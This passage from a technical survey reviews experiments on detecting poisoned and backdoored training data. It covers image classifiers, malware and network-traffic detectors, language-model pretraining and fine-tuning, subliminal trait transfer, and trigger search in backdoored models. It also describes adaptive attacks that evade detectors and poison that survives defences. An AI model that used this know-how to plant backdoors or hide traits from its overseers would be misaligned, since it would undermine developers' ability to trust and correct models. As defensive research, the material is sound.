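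Filters also struggled in a test of malware detectors, which learn to distinguish harmful programs from safe ones. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a targeted poisoning attack and tests it against several defences. Some removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, as in the 2018 experiments. Another trained models on five separate parts of the data and combined their predictions by vote. A few defences helped particular detectors, but none worked consistently. Most of the defences relied on poisoned files having an unusual loss or unusual representations inside a neural network, but these files were valid programs that looked much like the rest of the training data.

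## Experiments on detecting backdoored examples inside neural networks

Filters such as RONI cannot find backdoor poison, because it does not lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Many backdoor detectors therefore look inside the trained network.

In the example of the stop signs with a yellow square, the network recognises a genuine speed-limit sign by features such as the printed number, but it gives a poisoned picture the same label because the picture combines the features of a stop sign with the square. Since the label depends on different features in the two groups, their representations at a late layer may be separated. Detectors that look for this gap rely on an assumption called separability, and the evidence for it is mixed.

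### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for the gap as follows:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the representation at the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Sort the representations by class and treat each class separately.
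4. Compress each representation to ten numbers, because distances between very long lists of numbers are a poor guide to which examples are alike.
5. Split the class in two with 2-means clustering, which finds two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one.
6. Inspect the groups, especially the smaller one, and decide whether either is poison.

2-means always splits a class into two groups, even if the class is clean, so a further step is needed to decide whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding. The first was to compare the groups' sizes. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70/30, so a much smaller group is suspicious. The second was the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.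 The third and most reliable way was to remove a group, train a new network without it, and use that network to classify the removed examples. The new network mostly classifies genuine speed-limit signs correctly, but it classifies the poisoned pictures as stop signs.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the network's representations put 99.97% of the examples in the right group. Clustering the raw images put only 58.6% in the right group, so training the network makes the poison detectable. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. The attack on the reviews added the invented signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and relabelled them as negative.

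The method also found nearly all the poisoned examples when Chen and colleagues made a class more varied by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9. They suggest that the network must learn to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs, but does not need to learn the differences between digits that share a label.

These conditions were favourable, however, because the triggers were conspicuous and the poison made up roughly a tenth or more of the target class. On the traffic signs, the researchers could not plant a working backdoor with 10% poison or less.

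### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of splitting the class. Let R(x_i) be the representation of example i and R̄ the average over its class. The method subtracts R̄ from every representation and finds the direction v in which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector. The score is

τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².

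This is Sever's formula with representations in place of gradients. A group of poisoned examples far from the rest of the class increases the variance in one direction, so v points towards the group and its members get the highest scores. If ε is the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects, the method removes the 1.5ε highest-scoring examples from each class and trains a new network on the rest.

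Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, using a small coloured pixel, X or L as the trigger. In four of their eight main attacks with 250 images, the method removed every poisoned image. In the other four, it left between 7 and 57. Even then, the retrained network gave the attacker's label to triggered images at most 0.8 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images.

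The method also discards many clean images. With ε set to 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of them are clean. It would remove the same number from a dataset with no poison. Researchers have since applied spectral signatures to models of program code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

### Why a nearby group goes unnoticed

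The direction of greatest variation does not always point to the poison. Suppose that each representation has only two numbers and that 5% of a class is poisoned. Among the clean examples, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 2. The poisoned examples have the same spread, but their first number is higher by d on average. Mixing the two groups adds 0.05 × 0.95 × d² to the variance of the first number, which becomes

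1 + 0.0475 × d².

If d is 6, the variance is 2.71, which is more than 2, so v points along the first number. The average score is about 33 for poisoned examples and 1.1 for clean ones, so the method finds the poison easily.

If d is 3, the variance is only 1.43, so v points along the second number, where poisoned and clean examples look the same. Removing the top 7.5% of scores then removes about 7.5% of the poison, no better than picking examples at random. The method works here only if d is more than about 4.6. With 1% poison, d would have to be more than 10, so rare poison is harder to find even when it is equally far from the clean data.

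Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, address this by removing the clean variation first. Their method estimates the average μ and the covariance Σ of the clean examples, where the covariance describes how much they vary in each direction. It then rescales each representation h_i to

h̃_i = Σ^(−1/2) (h_i − μ).

After this step, called whitening, clean examples vary equally in every direction, and any extra variation is a sign of a separate group. The estimates have to come from robust statistics, which stay accurate when some of the data are bad. An ordinary covariance would include the extra variation caused by the poison, so whitening would remove that too.

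SPECTRE's score gives more weight to directions with extra variation. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) analyses a limiting case in which the score is (v · h̃_i)², where v is the direction of greatest variation after whitening. In the example with d = 3, whitening lowers the second number's variance among clean examples from 2 to 1. The first number now has the largest variance, 1.43, so v points to the poison. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, removing the examples with the top 7.5% of scores catches about 80% of the poison.

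Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor whenever a benchmark attack had worked, including in cases where earlier methods had no chance of working. Later tests on other data were less favourable.

### Combining two detectors on chest X-rays

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combined the two 2018 methods and tested them on small chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10. The fused score is the average of an image's spectral rank within its class, from 0 to 1, and a clustering flag of 0 or 1. Clustering flags the smaller group only if it makes up at most 35% of the class, a limit intended to prevent false alarms on clean classes. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the image.

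The table averages five training runs per setting. The ranking columns give the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Poison in dataset | Poison in target class | Spectral ranking | Caught by clustering | Fused ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
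| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, the fused score ranked images better than the spectral score alone. But clustering alone already caught nearly all the poisoned images, so fusion may have added little.

Both detectors failed on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, even though the trigger worked on 97% of test images. Half of the target class was poisoned, which probably put both groups above the 35% limit, and clustering flagged nothing. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral method failed, but a possible reason is that it scores each image by its squared distance from the class average. When half the class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the two groups, so both get similar scores. This fits the other rows too, since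 the spectral ranking gets worse in both datasets as the poisoned share of the class grows. A defender could have caught this attack by counting labels, because the target class had 10,000 images and the other nine averaged about 4,400.

The results on clean data are more worrying for everyday use. Clustering raised no false alarms on the 4,708 clean X-rays in any of the five runs. On clean CIFAR-10 it raised none in three runs, but in the other two it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images (3.46% and 3.00%). The five runs differed only in random seed, so a defender who ran the check once could wrongly conclude the data were poisoned. The representations for one CIFAR-10 class fill a table of about 5,000 by 8,192 numbers, so the check also needs a lot of memory, which matters in an enclave.

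### When poisoned and clean examples do not separate

Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around their detector in 2018, though they called for more work on the question. Attackers have since found ways around the detector. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues ran the main detectors against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on a dataset of German traffic signs, trying to use as little poison as each attack needed. Some attacks were adaptive, designed to keep the representations of poisoned and clean examples from separating. Others used a source-specific trigger, which works only on images from one class.

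The table gives the percentage of poisoned examples that each detector caught in some of these tests. The two rows for unpoisoned data give the percentage of clean examples that each detector flagged. Confusion training is Qi and colleagues' own method.

| Test | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, visible patch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
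| CIFAR-10, faint blended image | 65.6 | 91.8 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, source-specific | 0 | 25.3 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive patch | 0 | 1.1 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive blend | 0 | 51.6 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| Traffic signs, visible patch | 97.0 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| Traffic signs, source-specific | 99.5 | 98.7 | 0 | 98.5 |
| Traffic signs, adaptive patch | 0 | 64.7 | 0 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10, unpoisoned (flagged) | 3.5 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
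| Traffic signs, unpoisoned (flagged) | 7.1 | 39.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Every detector caught the visible patch. Activation clustering caught nothing in six of the 11 CIFAR-10 attacks. SPECTRE caught at least 77.8% of the poison in each of them, but none in four of the nine traffic-sign attacks. Many traffic-sign classes are much smaller than those in CIFAR-10, which may make it harder for SPECTRE to estimate the covariance of the clean data. On traffic signs, spectral signatures also flagged about a quarter of the clean images in the source-specific and adaptive-patch tests, so their detection rates make them look better than they were.

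These results suggest that separability is common when the trigger is conspicuous and poisoned examples are plentiful, but weakens when they are rare or when the attacker deliberately suppresses it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that it also weakens with subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10. Separability also depends on the network. Qi and colleagues found that the same adaptive attack left a much clearer gap in a network with 11.2 million parameters than in one with 270,000. A defender can therefore improve the chance of detection by choosing a suitable network for the check, even if the final model will have a different design.

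### Training a model to expose the poison

Qi and colleagues take this further. The attacker has to finish the poison before the defender starts training, so the defender can train a model whose only purpose is to reveal it. Confusion training works like this:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way, so that it learns both the real classes and any backdoor.
2. Continue training on the suspect data mixed with examples from a small clean reference set, giving the trusted examples random wrong labels. Draw new wrong labels at every step so that the network cannot memorise them, and give these examples more weight than the suspect ones.
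3. Flag the suspect examples whose labels the network still predicts.

The wrong labels break the link between a speed-limit sign's appearance and its label, but not the link between the yellow square and "speed limit", because no trusted picture contains the square. The network therefore gets most clean examples wrong and most poisoned ones right. The method repeats this process several times and discards the examples with the highest loss after each round, so poisoned examples make up a growing share of what remains.

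The trusted set can be small, from 250 to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, and needs no labels because the network from step 1 can supply them, but it must be free of triggers. The method also assumes that the backdoor survives the confusion, which is not true of every attack.

### Following the loss during training

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents Telltale, a method that requires no trusted data. Telltale records each example's loss at every epoch, on the theory that the network learns the backdoor as a separate task at its own pace.

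A simple rule about high or low loss would not work. In their tests on CIFAR-10, poisoned images with an ordinary trigger had a lower loss than clean ones, while images from a clean-label attack called Narcissus had a higher loss. Telltale therefore compares the shapes of the loss curves:

1. Discard the early epochs and keep the part of each curve after the model's loss on separate validation data has levelled off.
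2. Compress each curve with a small neural network to reduce random noise.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the curve as a sum of slow and fast waves.
4. Group similar curves with DBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions and does not need to be told how many groups to find.

The last choice matters most on clean data. When Gao and colleagues used 2-means instead, it flagged 51% of an unpoisoned dataset.

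When 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned with a visible patch, Telltale caught 99.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. Gao and colleagues also compared it with confusion training and with ASSET, which trains a network to have low loss on trusted examples and high loss on poisoned ones. Each cell gives the percentage of poisoned images caught, then the percentage of clean images flagged.

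| Test on CIFAR-10 | ASSET | Confusion training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91 / 1.5 | 12 / 8.3 | 96 / 0.6 |
| Source-specific trigger | 73 / 37.5 | 97 / 2.4 | 98 / 0.5 |
| Adaptive blend | 65 / 24.6 | 93 / 4.9 | 95 / 2.0 |
| No poison | – / 37.0 | – / 6.6 | – / 1.2 |

Telltale had the best figures in every row, but the Narcissus result is based on very few images. That attack poisoned 25 images, or 0.05% of the training set. Telltale caught about 24 of them but also flagged roughly 300 clean images, so only about 7% of the flagged images were poisoned. The paper's abstract gives 0.61% as the highest false-positive rate in any test, but the rates for unpoisoned data and the adaptive attack were higher. Confusion training's false-positive rate of 6.6% on unpoisoned data is three times the rate that Qi and colleagues measured, so these rates seem to depend on the details of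 the set-up.

The adaptive attack in these tests was designed to hide poison from detectors that examine representations, not to imitate the loss curves of clean examples. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Telltale would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

Telltale also works outside classification, because every trained model has a loss. In a test on estimating age from photographs, it caught all the poisoned images and flagged 0.04% of the clean ones.

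### Clustering without a neural network

Many security classifiers are built from decision trees, which have no inner representations to examine. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) therefore cluster the input measurements instead. They consider clean-label attacks, so all the poison is in harmless files or network traffic labelled "benign". This means the defender can trust the examples labelled "malicious" and needs no separate clean reference set.

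An effective trigger has to change measurements that strongly influence the classifier. The method therefore uses a decision tree to pick the most important measurements, 4 for network traffic and 16 for malware, and clusters the examples labelled benign by those alone. Clustering by all the measurements would not work well, because there are more than a thousand. Poisoned examples share the trigger's values, so they tend to fall into the same few clusters.

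To find those groups, the method trains a model on the largest benign group and all the malicious examples. It adds the 5% of groups on which this model has the lowest loss, retrains, and repeats until 80% of the groups are in the training set. It treats the rest as suspect. The defender can then remove the suspect groups, or keep them but replace their most important measurements with values from trusted examples. The table shows the percentage of malicious examples that the trigger made the final model classify as benign.

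| Data and share poisoned | No defence | Suspect groups removed | Measurements replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, 0.1% | 50.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Network traffic, 1% | 88.5 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Network traffic, 5% | 79.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| Malware, 1% | 34.3 | 7.0 | 25.1 |
| Malware, 2% | 59.4 | 21.0 | 68.2 |

Removing the groups worked well on network traffic and less well on malware. Replacing the measurements usually preserved more of the model's ordinary performance on network traffic, but when 2% of the malware data was poisoned, the attack succeeded more often with replacement than with no defence. Selecting suspect groups instead by how much the loss on each group fell after the model trained on it, and then removing them, reduced the attack's success rate in that test to 6.4%.

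Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could spread the trigger over both important and unimportant measurements. The poisoned examples would then be less likely to fall into the same groups, though the backdoor would probably work less often.

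## Experiments on screening training text for language models

In most of the backdoor tests on images and network traffic, at least one training example in a thousand was poisoned. Language models learn from much larger datasets, and an attack on them can succeed when a far smaller share of the data is poisoned. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. An attacker can poison the text used in either stage.

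### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained 72 models in all.

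The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured its effect by comparing how improbable the model's text was with and without the trigger. The attack clearly worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

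Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. When the researchers varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data.

These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether they would survive the fine-tuning that developers use to make a model safe. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

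The result is a problem for filters that remove a fixed percentage of the data, such as the most suspicious 5%. The largest model's 260 billion tokens would make about 155 million documents if each were as long as a poisoned one. Removing 1% of them would discard about 1.5 million, of which at most 250 could be poisoned. A filter that could not tell the poison from ordinary text would remove two or three poisoned documents and leave the backdoor intact. In a collection ten times as large, removing the same percentage would discard ten times as much genuine text, while the number of poisoned documents would stay the same.

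A filter's effect on a poisoning attack depends on the share of the poison it catches. This attack worked with 250 documents and failed with 100, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped it. An attacker who expected the filter could plant more, but would need about 2,500 documents to get 250 past a filter that catches 90% of the poison, and about 25,000 if it catches 99%. Even ordinary quality filters increase the number an attacker must plant, because they removed most of the pages with planted comments in the simulation by Graf and colleagues.

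### Screens that read the text

The simplest text screen counts how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a trusted dataset of similar size, then flags examples containing words that are far more common in the suspect data. If "invoice" appears 120 times in the suspect data and 100 times in the trusted data, the ratio is 1.2, which is unremarkable. If an invented word appears 250 times in the suspect data and never in the trusted data, the screen replaces the zero with a one to avoid dividing by zero, and the ratio is 250.

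Another screening method uses a language model to judge the training examples. The model can detect a harmful instruction or an answer that does not fit its question, even if every word is common, but it is much slower than counting words.

Both screens work well on conspicuous triggers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried them on a dataset whose poisoned examples contained an odd invented word. Both caught every poisoned example. Word counting flagged none of the other examples. The judge flagged 6% of them, but these were objectionable for other reasons. On a poisoned dataset about Israeli dishes, word counting caught nothing, but a judge that had been told about the attack caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones.

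A judge with a 6% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 3,000 examples in a fine-tuning set of 50,000, which may be an acceptable number to check. It would wrongly flag more than nine million in a set of 155 million documents, so this kind of judge is better suited to fine-tuning data.

Other screens look for outliers among embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts about similar things get similar numbers, so a recipe stands out in a collection of legal advice, but poison that stays on topic does not. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on contributed training examples. The poison read like ordinary text on the dataset's subject and contained nothing harmful. Most versions of the detectors found none of the poison, even though they flagged 2% of the examples, the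 same share as was poisoned.

### Poisoned code

A screen can apply more definite checks to code than to other text, because insecure code often breaks known rules. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) studied an attack that replaces secure code in a training set with code that does the same job but has a security flaw. The attack leaves the task description unchanged and uses no trigger.

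Improta compared activation clustering and spectral signatures, which look for poison in a network's representations, with Semgrep, a static analyser that checks code against a list of known weaknesses without running it. The training set had 1,200 examples.

| Share poisoned | Poisoned examples | Caught by Semgrep | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | 91 |
| 5% | 60 | 35 | 80 |
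| 10% | 120 | 73 | 62 |
| 20% | 240 | 149 | 38 |

Semgrep detected about 60% of the poisoned examples, regardless of the share of the data that was poisoned. When that share was 5%, however, only three in ten of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

The other methods did worse. Spectral signatures caught 28% of the poison at the 5% level on the model where they worked best, and only one in seven of the flagged examples was poisoned. Activation clustering was erratic even on clean data, where one version wrongly flagged 61% of the examples and another only 1%. Both methods depend on poisoned examples producing unusual activations in the model, and these examples did not because they had no trigger. Semgrep looks for the flaw, which the attacker cannot remove without defeating the attack, but it can miss flaws that its rules do not cover.

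### Influence scores

A defender can also ask which examples have the greatest effect on the model's behaviour. RONI answers this by retraining without each example, which is far too slow for a language model. An influence function estimates the answer from gradients instead. For a training example i and a trusted test example t, the influence is

I(i, t) = −g_t · H⁻¹ g_i,

where g_i and g_t are the gradients of the model's loss on the two examples, and H describes how those gradients change as the parameters change. The result estimates how the loss on t would change if training gave slightly more weight to i. In a model with one parameter and H = 2, a trusted example with gradient 3 and a training example with gradient −4 give an influence of 6. The positive number means that the training example makes the model worse on the trusted one.

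Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, used this to protect models that summarise documents. The poisoned summaries reversed the document's sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact or portrayed a social group unfairly. The method works like this:

1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect data.
2. Estimate each training example's influence on 1,000 trusted documents, using an approximation that avoids computing H in full.
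3. Keep the 20% of examples with the largest influence, positive or negative.
4. Check these for mismatched sentiment, toxic language, factual errors and bias, and flag any that fail a check.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the top 20% contained between 71 and 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the attack. In the best case, reversed sentiment with the BART-Large model, Thota and Nilizadeh report that 95% of the flagged examples were poisoned and that the method found 93% of the poison. The 93% cannot refer to all the poison, because only 86% of it was in the top 20% that the method went on to check. If it refers to the poison in that top 20%, the method found about 80% of all the poison in the best case and about 60% in the worst. In the best case, with 1,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, it would flag about 842 examples, of which 800 would be poisoned.

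The result is still useful because the checks only have to examine a fifth of the data. When the attacker included poison with less influence, the reported detection rate fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The checks also matched the four kinds of attack tested, so an attack with another aim might pass them.

### Subliminal learning

Screening text is harder when the text contains no visible sign of what a model will learn from it. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one language model to another through text that seems unrelated to that trait. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

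Training a student model on a teacher model's output makes the student more like the teacher in general. Cloud and colleagues proved that, if the two start from the same base model, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. A preference in the teacher slightly changes which numbers it writes, and thousands of these changes add up. Transfer is usually weaker when the two start from different base models.

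Egan and colleagues found the effect in all ten kinds of task they tried, including lists of minerals and summaries of news stories, but its strength varied. With the summaries, the student picked up a preference for whales almost completely but did not pick up a preference for giraffes at all. Other researchers have found that a trait can disappear when the student is used with different instructions from those it was trained with.

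A judge cannot find a reference to owls in a list of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's internal activity on 512 such examples with its activity on 512 ordinary ones and found no trace of the trait there either. Gradients partly revealed the trait for some datasets, but the researchers thought they would probably have missed it if they had not known what to look for. Draganov and colleagues report that poison related to subliminal learning survived all eleven data-level defences they tested.

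Such poison may still be detectable despite these results. If it changes a model's behaviour, the dataset as a whole must contain a signal that training can pick up, and a detector may be able to pick up the same signal.

### Testing a whole dataset for a suspected bias

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, developed a screen for social biases hidden in text written by a language model. If a model wrote the text under the influence of a prejudiced prompt, that prompt should make the text slightly more probable. For each example, the screen computes

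w = log p(response | question, suspected prompt) − log p(response | question),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the response. It then averages w over the dataset.

Any prompt changes the probabilities a little, so the average means nothing by itself. The screen therefore repeats the calculation with 20 harmless control sentences of the same grammatical form. The control for a prejudiced claim about a religious group, for instance, was a claim about volcanoes. The screen computes

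z = (average for the suspected prompt − mean of the control averages) / standard deviation of the control averages

and flags the dataset if z is above 3. If the control averages have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.005, and the suspected prompt has an average of 0.030, then z is 4 and the screen flags the dataset.

Averaging over many examples makes the bias detectable. Suppose the bias raises w by 0.05 on average, while w varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.5. The shift is a tenth of that standard deviation, which is too small to detect in one example. But the average of 3,700 independent examples has a standard error of about 0.008, and the shift is six times that.

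Cho and colleagues tested the screen with three models on creative writing and code.

| Suspected bias | Biased datasets flagged | Neutral datasets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Race | 5 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Income | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Gender | 1 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 15 of 24 | 0 of 12 |

Keyword filters and a language-model judge had already removed every example that referred to the groups concerned, so the screen detected a signal that they had missed. The screen raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 12 datasets are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the true rate were 22%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none.

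Religious bias had the largest average effect on the trained models and was the easiest to detect, but gender bias had the second-largest effect and was the hardest to detect. These results only partly support the researchers' claim that stronger biases are easier to detect.

The defender also has to suspect a particular bias before running the screen. In these tests, each model scored text that it had written itself, but a developer who downloads a dataset may not know which model wrote it. When a model from another family did the scoring, z rose for every prompt and neutral data triggered false alarms.

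### Tracing a trait to examples and tokens

Finding that a dataset carries a trait does not show which parts to remove. Data attribution tries to link a model's behaviour to particular training data, and influence functions are one such method. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three attribution methods on number sequences that carried a preference for an animal. They used three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, with three animals for each model.

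They ranked the data by its estimated effect on the student's tendency to name the animal, then trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth. Their measure of success was

(rate after the top tenth − rate after the bottom tenth) / (rate after all the data − rate before fine-tuning).

Suppose a model names dogs as its favourite animal 5% of the time before fine-tuning and 45% after training on all the data. If the rate is 35% after training on the top-ranked tenth and 15% after training on the bottom-ranked tenth, the score is (35 − 15)/(45 − 5), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the ranking did not separate the data.

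EK-FAC, an approximation to the influence function, performed best of the three methods. When it ranked single tokens, it scored between 0.25 and 1.30 in every setting. In one model, the top 10% of tokens passed on as much of a preference for dogs as the whole dataset did. EK-FAC was much less reliable when it ranked complete sequences, and its score was not significantly different from zero in three of the nine settings. The other two methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

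A likely reason is that only a few tokens carry the trait, and they are spread over many sequences. A sequence's score is the average over its tokens, so one important token among many irrelevant ones hardly changes it. In the screen by Cho and colleagues, by contrast, averaging helps because the weak signals all point in the same direction.

A simpler method usually did even better. It marks divergence tokens, the tokens on which teachers with different preferences disagree. A defender would rarely have those other teachers. Attribution does not require them, but the defender must still know the trait to measure each token's effect on it. Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain why the methods worked for some animals and models but not others.

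### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Two recent methods look for hidden traits that nobody has specified in advance. SALVE, the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), searches for a prompt that captures the effect of a whole dataset, so its output is readable text rather than a score. The researchers started with four datasets of 10,000 number sequences, each dataset carrying a preference for one animal, and replaced more and more of the sequences with unrelated numbers. As long as the diluted dataset still changed a student model's preference, SALVE found prompts that named the animal.

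The method of Egan and colleagues, STIFLE, compares several datasets from one teacher. It assumes that the teacher's hidden trait affects all of them to about the same degree, while the skills they teach vary. The method fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records the change in its parameters. Let Δ̄ be the average change and S the covariance of the changes. STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as

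û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the changes vary a lot. Suppose there are only two directions, one for the trait and one for a skill, and four datasets:

| | Change in trait | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Dataset 3 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Dataset 4 | 1.1 | 7 |
| Average | 1.0 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 5 |
| Average divided by variance | 100 | 0.8 |

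The average change points mostly towards the skill. After division by the variance, the result points almost entirely towards the trait. (The calculation is this simple because the two columns are uncorrelated.)

A defender can find out what the direction means by amplifying it in the model and reading the output. When Egan and colleagues did this, the model began to mention the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. They also estimated the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it on a tenth. The right amount of subtraction removed the preference without harming performance on the task.

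The method always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher. Egan and colleagues ran all their experiments on one model with 7 billion parameters, and the only traits they tested were preferences for animals. They did not test traits that appear only after a trigger. Such a trait might not affect every dataset to the same degree, which would violate the method's main assumption.

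### Checking the trained model

A defender can also examine the model after training, when the effects of many weak examples have accumulated in one set of parameters. The defender can then test the model's behaviour as often as necessary. An attacker can make the training text look harmless, but the attack achieves nothing unless the finished model behaves differently at some point.

Direct questions can sometimes reveal that a model has been poisoned. Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models about their preferences, and a second language model flagged a problem in 100% of the evaluations, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. The questions worked much less well on models that showed the planted preference only after a trigger.

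Thota and Nilizadeh check summarisation models for poisoning by making small changes to the opening sentences of documents, such as swapping letters or replacing a word with a synonym. They measure the relative increase in how often the model leaves those sentences out of its summary. A model that leaves out 5% of ordinary opening sentences and 46% of altered ones scores (46 − 5)/5, or 8.2. Clean models scored 3.0 on average. Models trained with 10% or more poison scored at least 8.2, and a threshold of 7.5 separated the two groups perfectly. It is unclear whether the gap would remain with much less poison.

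Backdoors are harder because the defender has to find the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test ways of finding triggers. In these tests, the defender has the model and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

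The simplest method was the most successful. It inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but such strings may exist for any model, with or without a backdoor.

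Hughes and colleagues gave the defender some help in this test by including the real trigger among the candidates and inserting each candidate where the trigger had been during training. A real defender would have to try several positions, and a multi-word trigger might not be among the candidates.

Ranking also fails when a model produces the unwanted behaviour too easily. In one model, the trigger ranked only 345th because so many other tokens had a stronger effect. To separate triggers from these other tokens, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly each token suppressed the link between the unwanted behaviour and the model's parameters. Keeping only the tokens that suppressed it strongly removed most of the false candidates and almost none of the real triggers.

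They also noticed that some backdoors changed a model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by up to 10 percentage points. Scores on three other standard tests changed by no more than about 2.5 points. A shifted TruthfulQA score could be a warning sign that is easy to check, but the researchers measured the change against a matching model trained without poison. Someone with only the suspect model would not know what its score should have been.

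## Experiments on detecting bad inputs when a model is in use

A defender who missed backdoor poison in the training data has a second chance to stop the attack, by checking each input for the trigger once the model is in use. Other bad inputs need no poisoned training data at all. Three kinds call for different checks:

- An input with a trigger, such as a stop sign with a yellow square on it, fools only a model that has the matching backdoor.
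- An altered input, which researchers call an adversarial example, is one that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong.
- A fake input, such as a synthetic portrait presented as a photograph, may not cause a classification error. A face-recognition system can correctly match a deepfake to the person it imitates, but that person was never in front of the camera.

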